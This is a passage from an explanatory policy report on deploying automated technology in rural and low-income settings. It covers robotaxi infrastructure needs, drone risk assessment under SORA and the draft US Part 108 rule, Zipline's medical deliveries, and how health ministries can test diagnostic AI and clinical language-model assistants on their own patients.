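Steep valleys, dense trees and tall buildings block or reflect positioning signals, as happened to Ohio's vans on their hilliest route. Deliberate jamming is a growing problem near conflict zones. A vehicle can use motion sensors to estimate its position when it loses the signal briefly, but small errors add up. If a van's estimate of its direction is off by half a degree at 55 mph, the van drifts sideways by about 20 centimetres a second and uses up its 75-centimetre margin in under four seconds.

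Robotaxis supplement satellite positioning by matching what their lidar and cameras detect against a stored map. This works well on a street full of walls and poles but is harder on a straight road between bare fields, where there is little to match.

A van carrying the developer's receiver can drive the route several times and log where the receiver loses its positioning corrections and for how long. The national aviation authority will often know about jamming, because pilots report it. The developer should also show what the vehicle does when its position estimate is wrong but looks normal, since the software can't respond to an error it hasn't detected.

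### Maps, lane markings and signs

A detailed map stores speed limits and the positions of lanes, stop lines and traffic lights, often to within centimetres. It lets a car prepare for a bend that its sensors can't yet detect, and it kept Iowa's van in its lane on unmarked roads and in snow. But the map can go out of date. A grader can shift the usual track on a gravel road in an afternoon, and a flood can wash the road away.

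Companies learn of road changes quickly in cities because many of their cars use every street. If a robotaxi passes a junction every ten minutes, the company can learn of new roadworks within minutes, but if one passes a farm road only twice a week, the map may be wrong for days and the first car to encounter the change may be carrying passengers. The regulator can test how fast a company updates its maps by moving a temporary sign on a closed road, letting one car pass it, and timing how long the correction takes to reach all the other cars.

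Standards for the painted lines and signs that driver assistance needs are often weakest for quiet roads. US rules require lane lines to reflect headlights with a minimum brightness on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or more, but road agencies can leave out roads with fewer than 6,000 vehicles a day, which include a large share of country roads.

The European project INFRAMIX has proposed sorting roads into five classes by the digital support they give automated vehicles. The classes run from A, where the road exchanges data with cars and can guide them, to E, where cars have only the road and its ordinary signs. Most rural roads would be in class E or just above it, so the scale does little to distinguish them, and a gravel road with no signs hardly fits it at all. *A Review of Physical and Digital Infrastructure Standards and Guidelines* (Zakaria, Getahun and colleagues, 2026) similarly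 finds current guidance on signs, signals, markings, communication and maps poorly matched to rural transport, although it also identifies some good practices.

Until better standards exist, a simple survey is more useful than a class. An ordinary car with lane-keeping can drive the route by day, at night and in rain while a passenger records each stretch where the system loses the lane. The same car can repeat the survey a month later, because lane markings wear and roadside plants grow.

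### Electricity

Electric vehicles need power for charging, but a power cut can also affect every other item on the list. It turns off traffic lights, and shuts down mobile masts and correction stations once their batteries run out. In San Francisco, Waymo began calling cars back at about 3 pm, two hours before the requests for help built up, because its own facilities had lost power.

A regulator can learn little from a national figure for access to electricity, since a village with a connection may have power for only six hours a day. Ten robotaxis that each drive 300 km a day and use 20 kWh per 100 km would need 600 kWh a day. A village solar grid with 50 kW of panels might produce about 200 kWh a day, and people already use most of that. The fleet would need its own supply or a depot in the nearest town, and the empty trips to and from the depot would use more electricity.

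The electricity company can supply a year of outage records for the depot and the route, and the mobile company can say how many hours each mast runs on batteries. The operator should then show that its cars can reach a safe place, even with a detour, on the charge they normally have left late in the day. This isn't guaranteed even in a city with many chargers, as San Francisco's stranded cars showed in July.

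### Remedies and their limits

Each of the usual remedies removes one dependence and tends to add another.

| Remedy | What it replaces | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite data link | A missing mobile signal | Needs open sky and a national licence, and adds cost |
| Model that runs on the device | The link to a data centre | Smaller model, often less accurate, and still needs updates |
| Driving without a detailed map | The survey and its upkeep | Depends on what the cameras can see |
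| Road upgrades | Missing lines, signs, masts or stopping places | Slow, expensive and in need of upkeep |

A satellite link is the most direct fix for a mobile dead zone in open country. It works less well in a forest or narrow valley, where trees or terrain can block the satellite signal just as they often block the mobile one. Services that connect satellites to ordinary phones carry much less data than a dedicated rooftop dish. Remote assistance can adapt by sending less data, but even a 200-kilobyte photograph takes 16 seconds at 100 kilobits a second, which is tolerable for a car in a lay-by but far too slow for one in a traffic lane.

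An AI service that runs its model on the phone doesn't need a signal each time it is used. A model with 4 billion parameters takes up about 2 gigabytes at 4 bits each. According to ITU (2026), the average mobile broadband subscription in low-income countries uses 3.4 gigabytes a month, so a single update could use more than half of that. Users may delay the update and keep using an old version. The small model also needs its own tests, because good results from the large model in the data centre don't show that the small one works well.

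Driving without a detailed map is attractive in rural areas because it saves the cost of surveying roads that few people use. But the car then has no stored lane to follow in snow and no warning of a sharp bend behind a hill. One compromise is to add a few local details to an ordinary navigation map, such as safe speeds for dangerous bends, known flood points and stopping places. These are cheap to collect and change less often than lane positions.

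### Whether to change the road or the vehicle

People who favor adapting vehicles to roads argue that there are too many roads to rebuild, and that a company selling a vehicle should make it work on existing roads. Roads also last much longer than electronics. Several American states installed roadside radios that used a standard called DSRC to warn cars of hazards. In 2020 the US communications regulator reassigned much of the frequency band to other uses and chose a rival standard for the rest. A county that had spent its road budget on those radios would have done better to spend it on lane markings.

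Adapting roads can be worthwhile because some changes are cheap and make automated driving much easier, as with regraded mine roads and Eiheiji's buried wire. Clear lines and signs also help human drivers immediately, even if robotaxis never arrive. But if a ministry requires upgrades before allowing any service, the poorest districts will wait longest, including those that would benefit most.

Much of the dispute is about money. Smith points out that first responders in San Francisco and Austin in effect subsidise automated vehicles by spending public time dealing with them. At the March hearing, city officials and Waymo agreed that the company relied too heavily on emergency crews to remove disabled cars. A rural district with volunteer firefighters is even less able to spare that time.

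A workable rule is that the public pays for what every road user gets, such as lines, signs, lay-bys and warnings of closed roads. The company pays for what only its vehicles need, such as correction stations, detailed maps, satellite links and recovery trucks. Suppose repainting 500 km of sealed road on the invented island costs $500,000 a year. Charging that to a robotaxi service with 20,000 trips a year would add $25 to each trip and probably end the service. Spreading it over the 50 million journeys that everyone on the island makes each year would cost one cent per journey.

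It is harder to decide who should pay for mobile masts, because a mast in an empty valley serves few residents but helps anyone who breaks down there. The island could share the cost with the mobile companies and the robotaxi operator, and keep robotaxis out of the valley until the mast is working or the cars have shown they can cross without it.

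## Approving drones over thinly populated land

Thinly populated land is one of the easiest places to get a drone approved, even though a robotaxi can get stranded there. Regulators worry mainly that a delivery drone will fall on someone, and where few people live, a falling drone will probably not hit anyone.

A short formula gives the size of that risk:

expected deaths per flight hour = failure rate × affected area × population density × chance of death if hit

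The failure rate counts only failures that bring the drone down. Suppose such a failure happens once in 10,000 flight hours, the falling drone affects 10 square metres (0.00001 km²), and it kills anyone it hits. Over land with 10 people per square kilometre, the expected number of deaths per flight hour is 0.0001 × 0.00001 × 10 × 1, or one death per 100 million flight hours. Over a city with 5,000 people per square kilometre, the rate is 500 times higher, or one death per 200,000 flight hours.

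JARUS's *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024), a risk method written by a group of national aviation authorities, sets a target of less than one death on the ground per million flight hours. With the same drone, the risk is one hundredth of that target on the rural flight and five times the target on the city flight. For comparison, driving 100 km at the US rural death rate causes about one death per million trips.

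The first two inputs are easy to underestimate. A fixed-wing drone 3 metres across that glides down at 10 degrees travels about 10 metres after dropping below head height, so it sweeps some 30 square metres before it starts to slide. Heat, dust and gusts that the developer never tested could also make failures more common. If both inputs were three times higher than assumed, the rural flight would still be about 11 times safer than the target, while the city flight would be 45 times more dangerous than the target. Low population density therefore gives a regulator some margin for error when approving a drone that nobody has tested locally.

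### How SORA turns risk into requirements

SORA has ten steps, most of which sort a planned flight into classes. EASA's *ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) added SORA's current version, 2.5, to the European Union's drone guidance.

The ground risk class depends on the drone's size and speed and on the number of people below. For a drone no more than 3 metres across and no faster than 35 metres per second, the class is 3 below 5 people per square kilometre, 4 below 50, 5 below 500, 6 below 5,000 and 7 below 50,000. The operator can then subtract roughly one point for each tenfold cut in risk that mitigations achieve. A parachute that softens the impact can lower the class by one or two points, depending on how well the operator proves that it works. If the final class is above 7, the flight is outside SORA and needs something closer to the certification of an ordinary aircraft.

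Air risk has four classes, from *a*, where crewed aircraft almost never fly, to *d*, where they are common. JARUS suggests that parts of Alaska and northern Sweden may qualify for class *a*. In the other classes, a drone flying out of its operator's sight needs some way to detect and avoid other aircraft. An operator can lower the class by flying only at certain times or within certain boundaries.

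The ground and air classes together set an assurance level from I to VI. The level determines how much evidence the operator needs for 17 safety objectives in areas such as design, maintenance and crew training. The table applies the method to an invented 3-metre drone with a parachute worth one point.

| Route | Ground class | With parachute | Air class | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small farms, quiet sky | 4 | 3 | b | II |
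| Same farms in the crop-spraying season | 4 | 3 | c | IV |
| Small farms and one market town | 6 | 5 | b | IV |
| Centre of a large city | 7 | 6 | c | V |
| Small farms near a major airport | 4 | 3 | d | VI |

The last row has the strictest requirements, although hardly anyone lives below, because empty ground does not reduce the risk to people in other aircraft. The spraying-season row depends on a regulator who knows the local air traffic and uses the power to raise the standard class. In the third row, one town raises the level for the whole route because SORA uses the highest population density along the route rather than the average. The operator can avoid this by flying around the town.

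The operator must also show that a drone out of control won't fly into a busier area. The area to check extends as far as the drone can fly in three minutes at top speed, with a minimum of 5 km. For a drone with a top speed of 35 metres per second, that is 6.3 km, so a launch site in a field may still need strong safeguards if there is a city within that distance.

SORA 2.0 had only three population density bands, which CASA, Australia's aviation regulator, considered too coarse for the country's vast empty areas. Version 2.5 has finer bands, and a country without a good population map can use written descriptions instead, such as "areas of small farms".

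SORA counts only deaths among people not involved in the flight. It leaves out privacy, financial loss and damage to critical infrastructure. It also excludes dangerous goods, so a clinic that wants to send infectious samples on the drone's return flight needs a separate approval.

### The unfinished American rule

In the United States, most commercial drones must stay within the operator's sight unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants a waiver or exemption. By December 2025, the FAA had approved more than 1,000 waivers for flights beyond the operator's sight, according to *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO. A proposed rule, Part 108, would replace much of this case-by-case approval with standard permissions.

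Population density and fleet size would decide which permission an operator needs. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* (BVLOS means "beyond visual line of sight") describes five categories of population density, with stricter conditions in the denser ones. The law firm Pillsbury says a simple permit would cover fleets of up to 100 delivery drones in the three least dense categories. Denser areas or larger fleets would require an operating certificate, which involves a longer review and closer oversight. *Matt Sloane Read the Entire FAA Part 108 NPRM* (Sloane, 2025) places typical suburbs in Category 3, so a permit would be enough for much home delivery as well as for flights over farmland.

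Drones would fly no higher than 400 feet and keep away from large open-air gatherings. Manufacturers would declare that their drones meet industry standards instead of going through the usual airworthiness certification. Operators would have to ensure adequate communications coverage along the route and have a procedure for losing the link to the drone.

Some drone companies think the proposal relies too heavily on population density. In comments summarised by DLA Piper (2025), they point out that many drones work over mines, building sites and energy facilities, where the owner controls who enters. SORA deals with this by giving controlled ground its own band, the lowest.

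Part 108 is not in force, so a small country that wants to copy the American approach has only a draft to work from. The FAA published the proposal in August 2025 and reopened part of it for comment in January 2026. It then missed Congress's deadline of 7 December 2026 for the final rule. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the next morning the rule was still with the White House's regulatory review office, where it had been since July.

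### Crowds that the map doesn't show

Average population density is a poor guide to the ground risk of a delivery flight because the drone is flying towards people. On a one-hour round trip over farmland with 20 people per square kilometre, a drone might spend one minute above a clinic where 200 people are waiting in a single hectare. The density there is 20,000 people per square kilometre, so that minute accounts for about 94 percent of the trip's ground risk. Moving the drop point to a fenced field away from the queue would remove nearly all of that risk.

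SORA's rule of using the highest density would account for the queue only if the map shows it. EASA's *Guidelines on static population density data* (2025) explains that the EU's map puts everyone at their home address, as if it were always night. The map uses the 2021 census, and the next is due in 2031. EASA adds land-use data to flag places likely to be busier by day, such as stations, parks and sports grounds. Farmland has no such flag, so the map would miss a weekly market in a field. The map shows roads but doesn't estimate how many people are on them, because EASA thought requiring a check at every crossing would be too cautious.

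Many countries have much older population data. The Democratic Republic of the Congo last held a census in 1984, and towns have since grown around mines and camps. SORA lets applicants correct a population map with satellite images, site visits and local knowledge. The easiest correction is probably to ask the district office when the market is held and ask clinics when they vaccinate, then schedule flights outside those hours.

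### Other aircraft at low altitude

Thinly populated land can have considerable low-level air traffic, including crop dusters and ambulance helicopters. Many aircraft broadcast their position through a system called ADS-B, and most of the American waivers rely on the drone receiving that signal. But GAO notes that crop dusters and some helicopters don't have to carry the equipment if they stay low and outside certain airspace. A drone that relies only on ADS-B can't detect aircraft flying without it.

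Drones in the United States must currently yield to all other aircraft. Under the proposed Part 108, crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position would have to yield to drones in many places. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) lists exceptions around airports and heliports, in busy controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. The new duty would therefore fall mainly on pilots flying over the countryside.

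Those pilots probably could not comply. A sprayer at 240 km/h and a drone at 100 km/h approach each other head-on at about 95 metres per second. A pilot who first spots the drone at 300 metres has about three seconds to react, and is probably watching for power lines. The National Agricultural Aviation Association's *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025) warns that many of the provisions "severely endanger" low-flying crewed aircraft. AOPA, the main association of American private pilots, wants drones to detect and avoid every aircraft, whether or not it broadcasts its position.

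SORA has a similar weakness. In quiet airspace below 500 feet, it relies on drones to avoid traffic mostly by descending quickly to a height where crewed aircraft never fly. Crop-spraying planes fly a few metres above the plants, so there may be no such height over a field during the spraying season.

Drones can carry cameras, or microphones that pick up engine noise, to detect other aircraft, though these add weight. People GAO interviewed said microphones work best in quiet, remote places, which suits rural routes. A country with ten spray planes and two helicopters could instead pay for a position beacon in each of them. Pilots of visiting aircraft would still need a warning before flying low in the area.

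### Lost signals and slow rescue

A drone that loses its data link usually continues along a stored route or returns to base, and it needs satellite positioning to do either. If someone is jamming satellite signals in a valley without mobile coverage, the drone may lose contact with its remote supervisor and be unable to find its way back. A regulator should see a flight test with the data link and satellite positioning both switched off.

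Jamming also makes the casualty formula less reliable, because a failure rate from normal operations is a poor guide to what happens when every drone in a district loses its position at once. Ten parachute landings in an hour might injure nobody on empty land, but the operator may have only one crew to retrieve the drones.

A person hit by a drone is also more likely to die in a remote place. A head injury that is survivable with a surgeon twenty minutes away may be fatal if the nearest hospital is five hours away. A damaged battery can set fire to dry grass, and the fire may spread a long way before anyone notices. Flying over thinly populated land is still generally safer, but an operator should have local contacts who can reach each part of the route and a plan for putting out a fire.

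### Blood and vaccines in Rwanda and Ghana

The best-known rural drone service, Zipline's, began in Rwanda, a densely populated country. Rwanda had about 500 people per square kilometre in its 2022 census, which puts its average square kilometre in the same SORA band as a suburb. At that density, the formula's original inputs give one death per 2 million flight hours, only twice as safe as the target. If the affected area is 30 square metres, the flight misses the target unless the drone is more reliable or its parachute works. Low density therefore can't explain why Rwanda approved Zipline's drones in 2016. The expected benefit is a better explanation, since hospitals needed blood quickly and the roads through the hills were slow.

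Nisingizwe and colleagues measured that benefit in *The Lancet Global Health* in 2022. They studied 12,733 blood orders that Zipline delivered between 2017 and 2019, 43 percent of them for emergencies. The average delivery took 49.6 minutes, 79 to 98 minutes faster than by road, depending on how they estimated the road time. After the service began, blood expiries at the hospitals fell by 7.1 units a month, a 67 percent reduction after a year, because hospitals no longer had to keep large stocks they might not use.

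The time saving is convincing because the gap is so large, even though the road times are partly estimates. The fall in waste is less certain, because a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other improvements at the hospitals, such as better training or record-keeping. The study also didn't measure whether more patients survived.

In a working paper, Jeon, Lucarelli and colleagues used the different dates on which Rwandan hospitals joined the service to study its effect on survival, the outcome that matters most. They found that deaths in hospital from heavy bleeding after childbirth fell by about half. The result is plausible because blood is a standard treatment for such bleeding. But each hospital has few of these deaths, so a modest change in their number changes the percentage a lot.

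Zipline began operating in Ghana in 2019 and delivers vaccines and medicines there as well as blood. The research organisation IDinsight compared clinics that used the service with clinics that didn't. Vaccine shortages were 60 percent shorter at the clinics that used it, and those clinics missed 42 percent fewer chances to vaccinate someone because vaccines were out of stock. The clinics weren't randomly assigned to the service, so some of the difference may have existed before it began. The evaluation did not measure illness or deaths.

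A ministry should still compare drones with more refrigerators, larger local stocks or motorcycle couriers, because none of this shows that drones are the best use of a health budget. The best choice will depend on the product. Blood platelets are a good candidate for drones because they last only about a week, while paracetamol keeps for years and can come by truck once a month.

### Checking the safety record

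Zipline said in early 2025 that its drones had flown more than 100 million miles without a serious injury. At about 100 km/h, that is roughly 1.6 million flight hours, which is too few to prove that the service meets SORA's target. With no deaths in that time, the true death rate could still be as high as 1.9 per million hours at the 95 percent confidence level, nearly twice the target.

A regulator could learn more from counts of less serious events. If a fleet had 160 unplanned landings in those 1.6 million hours, its failure rate would be one per 10,000 hours, which the regulator could put into the casualty formula along with the local population density. Zipline doesn't routinely publish such counts by country. Rwanda's and Ghana's aviation authorities can demand them, but researchers and neighbouring countries mostly have to rely on the company's summary.

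The reporting requirements in the American proposal are worth copying, even though it is still a draft. Operators would report each drone's flight hours, as well as unplanned landings, lost control or communication, and malfunctions that sent a drone into an unauthorised area. A small country could require the same reports in its contract and publish the totals.

### Test sites or first regulators

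Zipline has since expanded to Nigeria, Kenya and Côte d'Ivoire. In November 2025 the US State Department offered the company up to $150 million to help it expand its service from about 5,000 to 15,000 health facilities in the five African countries. The African governments would pay up to $400 million in fees for the flights, which may be difficult for them. Earlier in 2025, opposition politicians in Ghana warned that unpaid government bills could close three of the country's six drone bases.

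Critics say that African countries served as a testing ground for a product meant for richer customers. Zipline went to Rwanda when American rules made such a service nearly impossible, gained years of flight experience there, and now appears to be spending most of its new capital in the United States. Rwandans bore the risk that an early drone would kill someone. An African medical group, the Ghana Medical Association, also objected, asking the government in 2018 to suspend its drone contract and arguing that the health service had more basic needs.

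The other view is that Rwanda and Ghana were quicker to recognise a good use for the technology. Rwanda's government was a paying customer with a specific problem, and in 2018 it adopted drone rules that set safety goals without prescribing equipment, years before the FAA proposed something similar. African regulators have also helped to write SORA, the international method. JARUS lists staff from the aviation authorities of Ghana, Cameroon and South Africa among the contributors, along with employees of Zipline, Wing and other drone companies.

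For Rwanda, the second view seems more accurate, mainly because the people who lived under the flight paths also used the hospitals, and the service is still running ten years later. The term "test site" better fits the drone corridor that Malawi and UNICEF opened in 2017, whose stated purpose was to let companies and researchers try out their aircraft. Hosting a test site can still be worthwhile if the country gets something lasting from it.

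The critics' strongest point is that a company can take a decade of flight data to its next regulator, while the country that accepted the early risk may keep only a service contract. A government that agrees to go first can ask for more while the company still needs its permission. It could require a full copy of the flight and incident data, the right to share the data with other regulators, and a commitment to keep serving the clinics for some years after the trial ends. Sharing the data would also help the next small country, which would otherwise have to decide without it how much weight to give a foreign certificate.

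## Testing medical AI and chatbots for local patients and languages

When a health ministry buys software that reads medical images, the seller usually supplies an accuracy figure from another country. That figure depends on the patients, staff and equipment at the test sites, so it may not hold locally. Chatbots may also work badly in the languages that local patients and health workers use.

### What a positive result means

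Two numbers describe most diagnostic tests. *Sensitivity* is the share of ill people whom the test flags, and *specificity* is the share of healthy people whom it clears. A nurse looking at a positive result wants to know something else, namely how likely it is that this patient is ill. That also depends on p, the share of the people tested who have the disease:

share of positives that are right = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

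The table applies this to 1,000 people and a program with 90 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity.

| | 10% are ill | 1% are ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people flagged | 90 of 100 | 9 of 10 |
| Healthy people flagged | 90 of 900 | 99 of 990 |
| Share of positives that are right | 50% | 8% |
| Share of negatives that are wrong | 1.2% | 0.1% |

The program has the same sensitivity and specificity in both columns. Only the disease rate differs, which is called label shift. When 1 percent of people are ill, the program would need a specificity of about 99.1 percent for half of its positive results to be correct.

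When a disease is more common, a larger share of negative results are wrong. On a hospital ward where 40 percent of patients have the disease, about 7 percent of negative results are wrong, so a doctor there shouldn't rely on a negative result as much as a screening nurse can.

Sellers also often quote overall accuracy, the share of all results that are right. If 1 percent of people are ill, a program that calls everyone healthy is 99 percent accurate but misses every ill person.

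### Why sensitivity and specificity change as well

Sensitivity and specificity can change from one clinic to the next, although the formula treats them as fixed. People who come to a hospital with a bad cough tend to have more advanced tuberculosis than people found by a screening van in their village, and advanced disease is easier to see on an X-ray. A sensitivity measured in the hospital will therefore be too high for the van. HIV makes the signs of tuberculosis fainter, and scars from an earlier infection can look like a new one. The camera, the skill of the person using it and the light in the room also affect accuracy.

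Programs for the same task can also differ widely in accuracy. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* tested several for use in Indian public clinics. The programs screen for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes if left untreated. Sensitivity ranged from 60 to 98 percent and specificity from 14 to 96 percent. At 14 percent specificity, a program would send 86 of every 100 people without the disease to an eye doctor.

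The best program overall was right 88 percent of the time, but it found only 68 percent of the people with the disease. Of its positive results, 87 percent were right. From these figures, about 27 percent of the people tested must have had the disease. In a community where 5 percent have it, only about 47 percent of the program's positive results would be right. That share may be even lower in an ordinary clinic, because a skilled research optometrist took the photographs used in the evaluation.

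### Eye screening in Thailand and India

Thailand had about 1,500 eye doctors, including 200 retina specialists, for roughly 4.5 million people with diabetes. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes what happened when nurses used Google's system for grading photographs of the retina. The study is based on observations of and interviews with nurses at eleven Thai clinics.

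The software rejected about a fifth of the photographs as too poor to grade. Many clinics had no room that the nurses could darken, and it is harder to take a good photograph of the retina in a bright room. Patients whose photographs were rejected had to see a specialist, often in another town, even if nothing was wrong. The clinics also had to upload each photograph to a server, so a slow connection delayed the whole queue.

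A laboratory test on good photographs would have shown none of this. These findings also concern an early version of the system, and the next Thai study gave much better results. That study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, covers 7,651 patients whom the national programme screened between December 2018 and March 2020. The system was right about sight-threatening disease 94.7 percent of the time. *Effectiveness of AI-Based Tools in Detecting Diabetic Retinopathy*, a review of such programs in poorer countries, gives its sensitivity as 91.4 percent and its specificity as 95.4 percent. Retina specialists checked every photograph in the study as a precaution.

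The programme still referred 31.5 percent of patients, including those with poor eyesight or ungradable photographs as well as those with suspected disease. A ministry that used only the accuracy figures to plan specialist appointments would quickly run out of them.

Studies often leave ungradable photographs out of their published results. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* cites an earlier review in which nearly 31 studies did this. *Advancing healthcare with artificial intelligence*, a study in Brazil, started with 5,308 people and kept 4,590 after a quality check, so its accuracy figures exclude the other 14 percent.

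Suppose 1,000 people come for screening, 50 have the disease, and 20 percent of the photographs are ungradable. The software has 90 percent sensitivity and specificity on the rest. If the clinic refers everyone with an ungradable photograph, the specialist sees 312 people, of whom 46 have the disease. If it sends them home, the specialist sees 112 people, but the programme finds only 36 of the 50 cases, so its real sensitivity is 72 percent rather than 90 percent.

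In India, the Aravind eye hospitals have used Google's system to screen more than 600,000 people across Tamil Nadu, according to *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*. Its developers had trained it partly on images from Indian hospitals. The hospitals still checked its performance after those screenings, because camera settings, the way staff take photographs and the mix of patients can change over time.

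The review of follow-up appointments found that more people went to the specialist after AI screening, which is another advantage that accuracy figures don't measure. A likely reason is that they heard the result while they were still with the nurse, instead of waiting weeks for a letter.

Slow internet is now an avoidable problem for this kind of software. *A generalizability analysis framework for bias resilience* describes a 14-megabyte eye-screening model that grades a photograph in about 0.2 seconds on an ordinary processor. Clinics in India have tested a smartphone system that works offline. If a program never connects, the ministry needs another way to collect its results, because the program can go wrong for months without anyone at headquarters noticing.

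### Setting a threshold for tuberculosis

Tuberculosis software scores each chest X-ray, often from 0 to 100. People whose X-rays score above a chosen threshold get a sputum test, which can confirm the disease. A conditional recommendation from the World Health Organization (WHO), based on low-certainty evidence, allows such software to replace a human reader for people aged 15 and over. WHO (2025) kept the recommendation unchanged.

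Stop TB Partnership, an international alliance against tuberculosis, points out that an X-ray scored 30 by one AI product and an X-ray scored 30 by another are not equally likely to show the disease. *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey* compared 12 products on the X-rays of 774 people in South Africa. Some products were clearly better than others, and the right score threshold varied between products and even between versions of the same product.

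The ministry therefore has to choose a threshold for its own patients. WHO's *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters* (2021) sets out a procedure, which in its most thorough form works like this:

1. Choose one setting and one group of patients. A hospital clinic for people with coughs and a van that visits healthy villagers need separate studies.
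2. Give everyone who is eligible an X-ray, a score and a sputum test, whatever the score. WHO prefers a rapid molecular test, such as Xpert, as the reference standard, meaning the result that counts as the truth.
3. Continue until the study has enough confirmed cases. To measure a sensitivity of about 90 percent to within 5 percentage points, it needs 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05², or 138 cases.
4. For each possible threshold, calculate the sensitivity, the specificity, the number of missed cases and the cost of the sputum tests. WHO offers a free online tool for this.
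5. Choose the threshold that suits the programme's aims and budget, and check whether groups such as people with HIV need their own. Each group then needs its own 138 cases.

The third step is the most expensive because the study has to enrol many people, especially where tuberculosis is rare. If 10 percent of patients have the disease, the study needs 1,380 people, and at 2 percent it needs 6,900. On the invented island of 400,000 people, where the rate is 0.3 percent, it would need 46,000, more than a tenth of the population.

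WHO accepts a cheaper study design for such places. The ministry takes 138 confirmed cases from clinic records, each with a digital X-ray taken at diagnosis, and adds 138 people who tested negative. But patients in clinic records are often sicker than those a screening van would find, so the software may look better than it is. Several small islands with similar patients could also run one study together.

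This invented example shows the choice in the last step. A programme screens 10,000 people, of whom 200 have tuberculosis.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cases found | Sputum tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80% | 90% | 160 | 1,140 |
| 35 | 90% | 80% | 180 | 2,140 |
| 20 | 95% | 70% | 190 | 3,130 |

Lowering the threshold from 50 to 35 finds 20 more cases and requires 50 extra tests for each one. Lowering it further to 20 finds another 10 cases and requires 99 extra tests for each. If the laboratory can process only 1,500 samples, the two lower thresholds mainly create a backlog.

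*Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes a quicker way to set the threshold, used by a project in a poor district of Manila. The project started with a threshold of 25 because that matched its radiologists' referral rate of 35 percent. Referrals rose to 37.5 percent within two weeks, so it raised the threshold to 28. Eight months later, it was referring 32.6 percent of people and finding tuberculosis in 4.9 percent of everyone screened. After it raised the threshold to 32, referrals dropped below 25 percent and the share with confirmed tuberculosis fell to 4.2 percent.

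The project found 633 cases among 14,739 people, and its staff could work with the threshold. But the last change to the threshold may have caused the project to miss cases. Afterwards, for every 1,000 people screened, there were at least 76 fewer referrals and 7 fewer confirmed cases. If the new threshold caused the whole fall, the project missed one case for roughly every 11 tests it saved. Perhaps the later patients were healthier, but nobody can tell, because people with scores below the threshold didn't get a sputum test.

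Many studies do not test low scorers for tuberculosis. In Uganda, *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds* tested only people who scored above 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and had to make assumptions about the rest. If a study assumes that all low scorers are healthy, it will overstate the software's sensitivity. A programme can avoid this by testing a random sample of low scorers. If 2 of 500 randomly chosen low scorers have tuberculosis, a group of 5,000 low scorers probably contains about 20 missed cases, though with such small numbers the true figure could be several times higher or lower.

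Software updates can make a carefully chosen threshold obsolete. *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs* (Codlin, Vo and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of one product using a stored library of X-rays from community screening in Ho Chi Minh City. A ministry can check an update the same way, using the X-rays from its calibration study. The check takes a few hours of computing and no new patients, but the ministry needs the right to refuse the new version until the check is done.

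### Trials of assistants for health workers

A language model that comments on a whole consultation is much harder to test than a model that reads X-rays, because there is no single right answer to check it against and no single score for its performance. The best evidence so far comes from Kenya and Nigeria.

In Kenya, clinical officers with a three-year diploma provide much of the primary care. Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi, gave its officers a tool called AI Consult, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o. It reads the officer's notes in the background and shows green if it finds no problem, yellow if it has advice, and red to warn of something serious. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports that Penda checked 100 random cases from an earlier version before developing the tool further. Shroff (2025) reports in *Kenya's AI Consult reduces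 errors in 20000 clinical encounters* that officers with the newer version made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors in a study of about 40,000 visits.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then studied patient outcomes in a trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. Failure included death and symptoms that didn't clear up.

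Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the other group. After adjusting for differences between clinics and between officers, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The true effect could plausibly range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes the result as a 23 percent decrease in failures. That description is easy to misread because the raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI.

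Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's investigators, says treatment failure is so rare in primary care that a trial would need about 139,000 patients to detect a meaningful difference. No small country could run a trial that large, so the next section covers what they can do instead.

Other results favoured the tool. Experts who reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate if the officer had used AI. The tool cost 4 cents per patient and saved about 15 cents on antibiotics. But the officers with AI weren't measurably better at prescribing antibiotics or malaria drugs correctly.

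The trial in Nigeria gives a reason to be cautious about better notes. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports on 21 community health workers at two private clinics in Kano. For each of 660 patient visits, the health worker wrote a care plan, read a language model's comments on it and then wrote a revised plan. A doctor at the clinic examined the same patient separately and provided the actual treatment. Most patients with relevant symptoms also had laboratory tests for malaria, anaemia or urinary infection.

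The health workers liked the advice and changed their prescriptions for 54 percent of patients. In a blind review of a sample of the plans, academic doctors preferred the revised ones, but the doctors who had examined the patients thought the revisions were little or no improvement. Laboratory results showed that the advice had removed some needless malaria tests but added needless tests for the other two conditions, and that it hadn't helped the health workers find more disease.

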